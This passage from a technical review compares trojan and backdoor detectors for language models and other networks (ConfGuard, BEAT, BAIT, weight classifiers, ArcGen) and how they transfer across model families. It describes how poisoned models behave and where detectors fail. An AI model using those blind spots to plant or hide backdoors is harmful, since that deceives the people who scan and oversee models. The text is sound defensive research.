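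|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 95% | 3% | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 7% | 0% | 82% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 7% | 21% | 63% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 95% | 4% | 0% | 63% |
| Vicuna 13B | 100% | 2% | 0% | 32% |

ConfGuard's false positive rate ranged from 32% to 82%, so a fixed confidence rule can perform very differently on different models. But the trojan's behaviour mattered even more. On adapters that made the model refuse harmless requests, ConfGuard caught every triggered prompt on all five models and flagged only 6% to 12% of clean ones. Obidov and colleagues attribute this to the stock phrases in refusals, which models produce with high confidence.

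A third detector, BEAT, sets its threshold separately for each base model, but its performance still varied widely between them. It adds the suspect prompt to a harmful request and checks whether the model becomes less likely to refuse. On adapters that produce harmful answers, BEAT caught 94% of triggered prompts on Llama 2 but only 3% on DeepSeek and 4% on OpenChat. It may have failed on DeepSeek because that model already answered 25% of harmful requests without a trigger, but this doesn't explain the result on OpenChat, which answered only 4%.

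ONION, which removes words that make a prompt less fluent, had the same results on every model because it uses only the prompt. It therefore has no transfer gap, but it caught only 72% of triggered prompts.

### Scanners that work without example models

BAIT (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the scanner that searches for the attacker's target text, also has no classifier to train. During poisoning, the model learns to predict each word of the target from the trigger and the target words before it. The scanner exploits the link between the target words, which can remain strong without the trigger.

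This argument applies to any model that generates text one token at a time, which is a good reason to expect the method to transfer. The threshold of 0.9 may not, because families may differ in how confidently they produce ordinary stock phrases. ConfGuard's results suggest this is a real risk, although the two detectors measure confidence differently. The method also relies on a fixed target. A trojan that makes a model write insecure code may produce different code each time, leaving no single sentence to recover.

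Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take a related approach but recover the trigger. They found that trojaned language models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. Their scanner extracts some of these examples from the model, then looks for candidate triggers that produce the unusual outputs and attention patterns typical of a trojan. It needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or target and only has to run the model. It would presumably extract fewer poisoned examples from a model family that memorises less.

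In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tested a scanner on models from several families, including Phi and Llama. The scanner tries rare and special tokens in realistic contexts, checks whether the model responds with suspicious actions, such as a request to run a program, and returns one of three verdicts.

| Model | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
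| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The scanner never labeled a model clean, so it can't be used to approve one. If a user investigates every "suspicious" verdict, the false positive rate is 100%. If the user acts only on "backdoored" verdicts, the scanner detected four of the five backdoored models and raised no false alarms, but only 17 models were clean, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 20%. Tanveer used these same models, some of them related versions of one another, to refine the rule for combining evidence, and says that the counts don't estimate accuracy on other models. The backdoored model that the scanner failed to confirm involved GGUF, a file format for running models locally, but Tanveer doesn't claim that the format caused the miss.

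Another approach, model diffing, compares a suspect model with the base model it came from. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) translated the differences into ranked lists of words. If a trojan makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top. Their best method put a word related to the trojan in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. But they built every model from Qwen3.5-4B, so the study doesn't test transfer to other model families. They also stress that their score is for comparing methods and is not a detector.

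For each trojan, they also trained the stricter clean control described earlier, which is trained on the trigger paired with normal answers. Two results that had looked like successful detections also appeared in these controls, so the methods had picked up signs of the fine-tuning rather than the trojan. None of Lelle's clean adapters had seen the trigger in training, so they did not provide this control.

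### Which disagreements are real

The studies differ so much in what they tested that their headline results are hard to compare directly.

| Study | What the detector judges | Base models | Carried to a new base model | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanna | Records of agents' actions | 6 | The whole detector | 40 traces per model, 49.2% accuracy |
| Lelle (behaviour) | Adapters | 3, from 2 families | Two thresholds | 4 Llama adapters, all correct |
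| Lelle (weights) | Adapters | 3, from 2 families | The choice of statistic | 6 Llama adapters, AUC 0.56 |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Prompts | 6, from 3 families | Apparently only the method | New backdoors, AUC 0.60 to 0.81 |
| Obidov and colleagues | Prompts | 5, from 3 families | The settings, with a new threshold for each adapter | 75 adapters, 98.5% caught, 3.4% false positives |
| Tanveer | Models | Several | One rule, refined on the test models | 22 models, 4 of 5 confirmed |
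| Petrowitsch and colleagues | Differences from a base model | 1 | Nothing | 12 settings, 11 successes |

Sanna concludes that detectors fail on other language models, while Lelle concludes that a detector transfers without retuning. These conclusions don't really conflict, because the detectors use different kinds of measurements. Lelle's scores have a natural zero. A meaningless phrase should have little effect on a clean classifier of any family, so the classifier's score stays near zero and one threshold can serve both families. Sanna's features include times in seconds and output sizes, whose normal values depend on the model and the computers running it. Lelle's detector would lose its advantage on a family where odd phrases easily changed the outputs of clean classifiers, and testing one clean Llama adapter isn't enough to rule that out.

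The studies also used weight differences in different ways and got different results. Petrowitsch and colleagues got their best results by examining each suspect model's own difference from its base model. Mahmoud and colleagues based a comparison method on weight differences, and it did badly. That method took a direction from one backdoor and used it to look for others. Both results make sense if each trojan changes the weights in its own way.

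Researchers disagree about whether trojans leave the same signs in different model families. Mahmoud and colleagues argue that many backdoors rely on a common mechanism that appears in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. Lelle trained Qwen and Llama on the same poisoned data, and they learned different triggers. Their weights also changed differently. The norms became more uneven in the small Qwen model, while in Llama they rose on average without becoming more uneven. Lelle's evidence is more direct because only the base model varied, but it comes from a handful of adapters with one trigger. Lelle also didn't compare the two families further inside the network, so they could still share a mechanism there. To test the claim of a common mechanism properly, researchers could train both families on the same set of, say, ten trojans and compare their internal features in a shared autoencoder.

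## Adapting a detector to a new model family

When a detector works badly on a new model family, the remedy depends on which models the developer has and whether the developer can read their weights. In this table, "labelled models" are clean and trojaned models whose status the developer knows.

| What the developer has | Remedy | What it can fix |
|---|---|---|
| Clean models from the new family | Reset the threshold | Scores that have shifted up or down |
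| About 50 labelled models from the new family, with their weights | Fit a linear weight classifier | A lost ranking, in that family only |
| Labelled models from other families, with weights for every model | Train on features that ignore the order of neurons and layers | Possibly a lost ranking, but nobody seems to have tested this |
| Many labelled models from several other families, and query access to the new model | Train ArcGen | Part of a lost ranking, if the number of classes stays the same |

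### Resetting the threshold with clean models

Suppose the developer has 99 clean models from the new family. The developer runs the detector on all of them, finds the fifth-highest score, and from then on flags any model that scores higher.

The expected false positive rate is then 5% or less. A new clean model, drawn in the same way as the other 99, is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. It scores above the fifth-highest of the 99 only if it is in the top five of the 100, which has a 5% chance, and ties can only lower that. With *n* clean models and a threshold at the *k*th-highest score, the expected rate is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), whatever the distribution of scores. Guaranteeing an expected rate of 1% or less this way takes at least 99 clean models, with the threshold at the highest score.

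The actual false-positive rate depends on which 99 clean models the developer draws, and has a 95% chance of being between about 1.7% and 10%. With 999 clean models and a threshold at the 50th-highest score, that range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%.

The method works poorly for detectors that give only a few distinct scores. Reese and colleagues mention detectors from the December 2020 TrojAI round that returned only 0.1 or 0.9. If such a detector gives 0.9 to ten of the 99 clean models, the fifth-highest score is 0.9. No model can score higher, so the detector never flags anything.

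Setting a threshold from clean examples also works for screening inputs. *A Multi-Domain Trojan Detector for Deep Neural Networks* (Asokraj, 2023) estimates how much noise it takes to change a model's answer to an input, since triggered inputs tend to need more. It sets the threshold using a small set of clean inputs and a tolerated false positive rate.

Resetting the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't restore a lost ranking. The next table shows what a perfectly reset threshold can achieve at a 5% false positive rate, assuming both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread.

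| AUC in the new family | Trojaned models caught |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.60 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 32% |
| 0.90 | 57% |
| 0.95 | 75% |
| 0.99 | 95% |

A developer with only clean models can't tell which row applies, because the false positive rate will look right even if the detector is useless. The developer can check with little effort by planting trojans in ten models of the new family. If the detector misses all ten, it probably can't find trojans of that kind, since a detector that caught 30% of them would miss all ten only about 3% of the time.

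### Fitting a linear classifier to the weights

If the ranking is lost and the developer can read the weights, the simplest option is to train a new detector for the family. Huster and colleagues do this with a linear classifier, in these steps:

1. Choose the weight arrays. Fit a small classifier to each array using some of the labelled models, measure its AUC on the others, and keep the 25 best arrays. Otherwise, an embedding array with 20 million weights could crowd out a normalisation layer with 64, even if the small layer is more informative.
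2. Subtract the reference model's weights, if the models share a common ancestor.
3. Divide each array by its standard deviation.
4. Sort the values in each array, if the models began from random weights.
5. Choose the individual weights. Treat each weight as a detector by itself and keep the 1,000 with the largest |AUC − 0.5|. A weight with an AUC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, because the classifier can give it a negative coefficient.
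6. Fit a logistic regression to those 1,000 values. The only setting left to tune is the strength of the penalty on large coefficients.

Subtracting the reference weights and then dividing by the standard deviation works better than doing either alone. Suppose an array's weights have a typical size of 0.05 and fine-tuning changes them by about 0.001. Dividing the array by its standard deviation leaves the change at about 2% of the typical weight. If the developer subtracts the reference first, only the change remains, and dividing it by its own standard deviation rescales it to a typical size of 1.

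Sorting each network's weights removes the effect of neuron order. For example, the weights (0.3, −0.1, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3, −0.1) both become (−0.1, 0.3, 0.8). The neurons in fine-tuned models are already in matching order, so the developer should skip sorting for these models.

Huster and colleagues entered the method in six TrojAI rounds. The table gives the AUCs on the hidden test models without sorting.

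| Round | Task | Linear classifier | No reference subtraction | No array selection | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
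| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

These are strong results for such a simple method, especially since the other teams generally tailored their detectors to each round. Subtraction made no difference in the two reinforcement-learning rounds, presumably because those models were trained from random weights and had no common starting model.

In Round 13, the important exception, the test models differed from the training models, and only a form of trigger inversion scored above 0.8. A developer who expects attacks unlike those in the labelled models shouldn't rely on this classifier.

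The method generally needs about 50 labelled models per architecture. Forty were enough in round 15, and 20 were enough for small clothing classifiers after sorting, but about 23 were often too few in round 9. One reason it needs this many is that a large network has so many weights to choose from. With 25 clean and 25 trojaned models, a weight unrelated to the trojan has about a one-in-several-thousand chance of an AUC above 0.8 or below 0.2. Among ten million such weights, more than a thousand would do so by chance, enough to fill the method's whole selection of weights.

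TrojAI's simple image classifiers took 5 to 10 GPU hours each to train, so 50 models would take 250 to 500 GPU hours at that rate. That is reasonable for a family the developer will scan often. The resulting detector works only for that layout of layers, so the next family needs another 50 models.

### Features that ignore neuron order

A team at SRI International tried to build weight detectors that could run on any architecture. Reese and colleagues describe the method, which uses functions whose output stays the same when the neurons are reordered.

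The idea is easiest to see with three inputs. A general formula with terms up to the second power has 13 coefficients: one constant, three for the inputs and nine for their products. If swapping inputs must not change the result, many of these coefficients have to be equal, and the formula reduces to

*f*(*x*) = *a* + *b* Σ*x*ᵢ + (*c*₀ − *c*₁) Σ*x*ᵢ² + *c*₁ (Σ*x*ᵢ)².

This has four coefficients however many inputs there are, so the detector has less to learn from the same labelled models.

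A detector should ignore the order of the rows and columns in a weight matrix *X*. For example, the sum of *X*ᵢₖ*X*ₗₖ*X*ₗⱼ over all four indices stays the same when the rows or columns are reordered, because only the order of its terms changes. The SRI team built neural networks from layers based on sums and products of this kind.

For most rounds, the team reduced each layer to 100-bin histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, then ignored the order of the layers. Networks with 20 and 50 layers both become collections of histograms, so the same detector can run on either. The team expected this to help with unseen architectures, reasoning that a trojan in part of a network often affects the whole network.

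The detection scores were mostly mediocre. The histogram version reached an AUC of 0.98 in a reinforcement-learning round, but only 0.88 in round 10 and 0.68 in round 11. The linear classifier reached 0.96 and 0.99 in those last two rounds. On PDF malware classifiers, the histogram version scored 0.67 and a version that read the raw weights scored 0.80, which suggests that the histograms discard useful information. But the raw version needs so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights don't fit on a 24 GB graphics card, and the team tried it only on the small malware networks.

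Ignoring layer order may also discard too much information, since the same change can mean something different near a network's output than near its input. None of these scores comes from a test that held out an architecture, so they don't show whether the method transfers. A developer who has weights but no labelled models from the new family could reasonably try the method, but it isn't yet dependable.

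### Training ArcGen on several families

ArcGen, the learned-query detector introduced by Yang and colleagues, needs many shadow models from other families, but no models from the new family and no access to weights. The developer trains clean models in each of these other families, then plants the same trojans in all of them, so that each trojan exists in several architectures.

To score a model *m*, ArcGen sends it a learned set of queries *q* and joins the resulting class probabilities into one vector, *p* = *m*(*q*). MNTD would pass this vector straight to its classifier, but ArcGen first passes it through two fully connected alignment layers, which produce a feature vector *e* of the same length. A small network then turns *e* into a score.

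Training adjusts the queries, the alignment layers and the scoring network together. The basic detection loss is the average error over all *M* shadow models,

*L*_detect = (1/*M*) Σ ℓ(score(*m*), *b*),

where *b* indicates whether the model is trojaned. By itself, this loss does nothing to discourage features that work only in the tuning families.

So ArcGen adds an architecture classifier *D*, which tries to identify a model's family *i* from its features. Its loss is the average cross-entropy,

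*L*_arch = (1/*M*) Σ CE(*D*(*e*), *i*).

The architecture classifier is trained to lower this loss, while the queries and alignment layers are trained to lower *L*_detect − λ*L*_arch, which favors raising *L*_arch. The weight λ, which Yang and colleagues fix at 1, sets the importance of hiding the architecture relative to detecting trojans. With three equally common families, a classifier that can only guess has a loss of ln 3, about 1.10. A loss well below that means the features still reveal the architecture.

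A gradient reversal layer between the features and the architecture classifier, *D*, makes it possible to train both in one pass. It leaves the features unchanged on the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient on the backward pass. The same calculation that makes *D* better at recognising families therefore makes families harder to recognise from the features. The signs are worth checking when reimplementing ArcGen, because the paper's pseudocode appears to update *D* with the negative of its own loss, which would train it to misclassify families. The equation in the main text has the correct sign.

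The third loss uses the matched trojans. For each group of *n* models that have the same trojan but different architectures, ArcGen averages the cosine distance over all pairs, and then adds up the groups:

*L*_match = Σ_groups [1/(*n*(*n* − 1))] Σ_{*k*≠*l*} (1 − cos(*e*ₖ, *e*ₗ)).

Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. The feature vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a distance of 0, so one family can respond more strongly than another without penalty. ArcGen takes a training step on this loss once every five passes through the models.

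ArcGen sets randomly chosen weights in each shadow model to zero during training. Yang and colleagues call this architecture randomisation, but it only produces damaged versions of the same architectures and can't turn a convolutional network into a transformer. Zeroing weights probably helps by stopping the detector from relying on details that a small change to a model would destroy.

### What each part contributes

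Yang and colleagues removed ArcGen's parts one at a time and retrained it on traffic-sign models. The next table gives AUCs for patch (BadNets) trojans. The averages cover three seen and three unseen architectures, and "Overall" is the paper's figure for all models together.

| Version | Seen average | Unseen average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ArcGen | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| No matched-trojan loss | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
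| No architecture classifier | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Neither alignment loss | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| No random masking | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| No alignment layers | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The two alignment losses are largely redundant with each other. Removing either one lowers the score on unseen architectures by at most 0.04, but removing both lowers it by 0.27. With both removed, ArcGen scores almost exactly the same as MNTD on the same models (0.91 on seen architectures and 0.53 on unseen ones). The extra layers and random masking therefore don't improve transfer much by themselves.

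The matched-trojan loss adds so little here that a developer could probably drop it if matching trojans across families were difficult. The result was similar for trojans that blend a faint pattern into the whole picture.

The bottom row shows the training failure described earlier. For that test, Yang and colleagues moved the alignment layers into the scoring network, which kept the detector's capacity the same but made the alignment losses act directly on the models' outputs. As a result, detection was close to chance even on the seen architectures.

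ArcGen is worth the effort when a developer expects several new families that share one task and can't build labelled models of each. It needs retraining whenever the number of classes changes, and a developer who has 50 labelled models and access to their weights may do better with a linear classifier built for that family.

### The risk of removing the trojan signal

Removing information about the architecture from a detector's features can also remove information about the trojan, most obviously when trojans are more common in some tuning families than in others. Suppose two families are equally large, but 80% of the models in family A are trojaned and only 20% of those in family B. A feature that perfectly identifies trojaned models also predicts a model's family 80% of the time. With this feature, the architecture classifier's loss is 0.50, compared with 0.69 for random guessing.

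Training can raise the architecture loss by making the feature less informative. Erasing the feature completely would lower the combined loss by 0.19λ through the architecture term and raise it by 0.69 through the detection term. At λ = 1, erasing it raises the combined loss, but when λ is above about 3.6, a detector that can't find trojans at all has the lower combined loss. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using equal numbers of clean and trojaned models in every family.

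Balance doesn't remove the risk entirely. If trojans leave one sign in ResNets and a different sign in MobileNets, each sign indicates the architecture as well as the trojan, and training will tend to suppress both. Only signs common to both families are safe from this, and they may be weaker.

The traffic-sign experiment gives little evidence that alignment removes useful information, since the alignment losses raised the average AUC on seen architectures from 0.90 to 0.98. On handwritten digits with patch trojans, however, ArcGen scored 0.83 on the simple network, below MNTD's 0.88. Yang and colleagues tried and failed to build trojans tied to one architecture, but their attempt was too small to settle the question. A developer can check for the problem by training a version of the detector with λ set to 0 and no matched-trojan loss. If this version does clearly better on held-out models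 from the tuning families, the alignment is removing useful information.

### Choosing the tuning families

Tuning a detector on more model families doesn't always improve its performance on unseen ones. When Yang and colleagues tuned ArcGen on just the simple network and MobileNetV2, it averaged 0.87 on the unseen ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0. When they added SENet18 and ResNet18, the average fell to 0.82, even though the larger set presumably required twice as many shadow models.

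Yang and colleagues' results show how the obvious way to choose a set of families can go wrong. That method leaves out each family in turn and picks the remaining set that does best on the missing one. The next table covers the four possible sets of three from a pool of four.

| Family left out of the pool | ArcGen's AUC on that family | Average AUC on ShuffleNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 |
|---|---|---|
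| ResNet18 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Simple network | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| SENet18 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

A developer who picked the set with the best score in the middle column would have missed the one that worked best on the two new architectures. The set without MobileNetV2 came second in the middle column and last in the right-hand one. Comparing scores within the middle column is unfair because each set is tested on a different architecture, and ResNet18 is an easy test when SENet18 is still in the set.

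Reserving one or two families and scoring every candidate set on them is better. The reserved families should resemble the models users will scan, so a developer who expects compact networks should reserve a compact family. The final test then needs families that were not used to choose the set.

### Combining detectors

Averaging the scores of several detectors can help or hurt on a new model family, depending on which of them transfer. Suppose two detectors make independent errors and each has an AUC of 0.92 on its tuning families. If both transfer fully, averaging their scores raises the AUC to about 0.98. If one drops to chance on the new family but its scores stay as spread out as the other's, the average has an AUC of about 0.84, which is worse than using the good detector alone. Without labelled models from the new family, a developer can't tell which case applies.

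Combining detectors can work very well when labelled models are available. When Reese and colleagues combined TrojAI detectors, linear and support-vector methods often did badly on holdout models. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, did better. The table gives cross-entropy on the holdout models, where lower is better.

| Method | Round 3 (images) | Round 6 (text) |
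|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Linear merging (LASSO) | 0.171 | 0.343 |
| Forest, best single team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Forest, all eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |
| Forest, selected detectors from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |

Reese and colleagues chose detectors for their forests by grouping those that ranked models similarly, taking the best from each group and dropping any that added little. The selected forests used only 5 of 17 detectors in round 3 and 4 of 7 in round 6. Forests that combined detectors from several teams did better than forests limited to one team's, probably because the teams' detectors made different mistakes.

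These forests were trained on hundreds of labelled models of the same kinds as the holdout models, so the results don't show that a forest would transfer to a new family. It could easily fail, because each tree splits the models at fixed scores. If a detector's scores are all 0.3 higher in the new family, every split on that detector will be 0.3 too low.

Clean models from the new family offer a partial fix. The developer can replace each detector's score with the share of clean models that score lower, and average these shares. A model that scores above 96 of 99 clean models on one detector and above 50 on another gets 0.97 and 0.51, which average 0.74. This puts all the detectors on the same scale, but it doesn't help a detector that no longer ranks trojaned models above clean ones. The threshold for the average should come from a separate set of clean models.

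### Routing models by family

A developer can keep a separate detector for each model family and test each model with the detector for its family. Huster and colleagues used nine classifiers this way in round 9. Each classifier could use the signs of a trojan that worked best in its family and have its own threshold.

Routing a model to the detector tuned on its family is easy with access to the weights, because the names and shapes of the arrays usually identify the architecture. The developer should check the arrays rather than rely on a settings file, where an attacker can put a false name. With only query access, the router would have to predict the family from the model's outputs. The architecture signal that ArcGen is meant to remove would help with this, but a wrong prediction would send the model to a detector tuned on another family.

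Most of the effort goes into building the models. Covering four architectures and three tasks, with 50 labelled models for each combination, would take 600 models. Routing also needs a rule for families that no detector covers. Sending such a model to the detector for the most similar family would bring back the original transfer problem without warning the user. It is safer to send it to a detector built for transfer, such as ArcGen if the number of classes matches, and to mark the result as coming from an unseen family.
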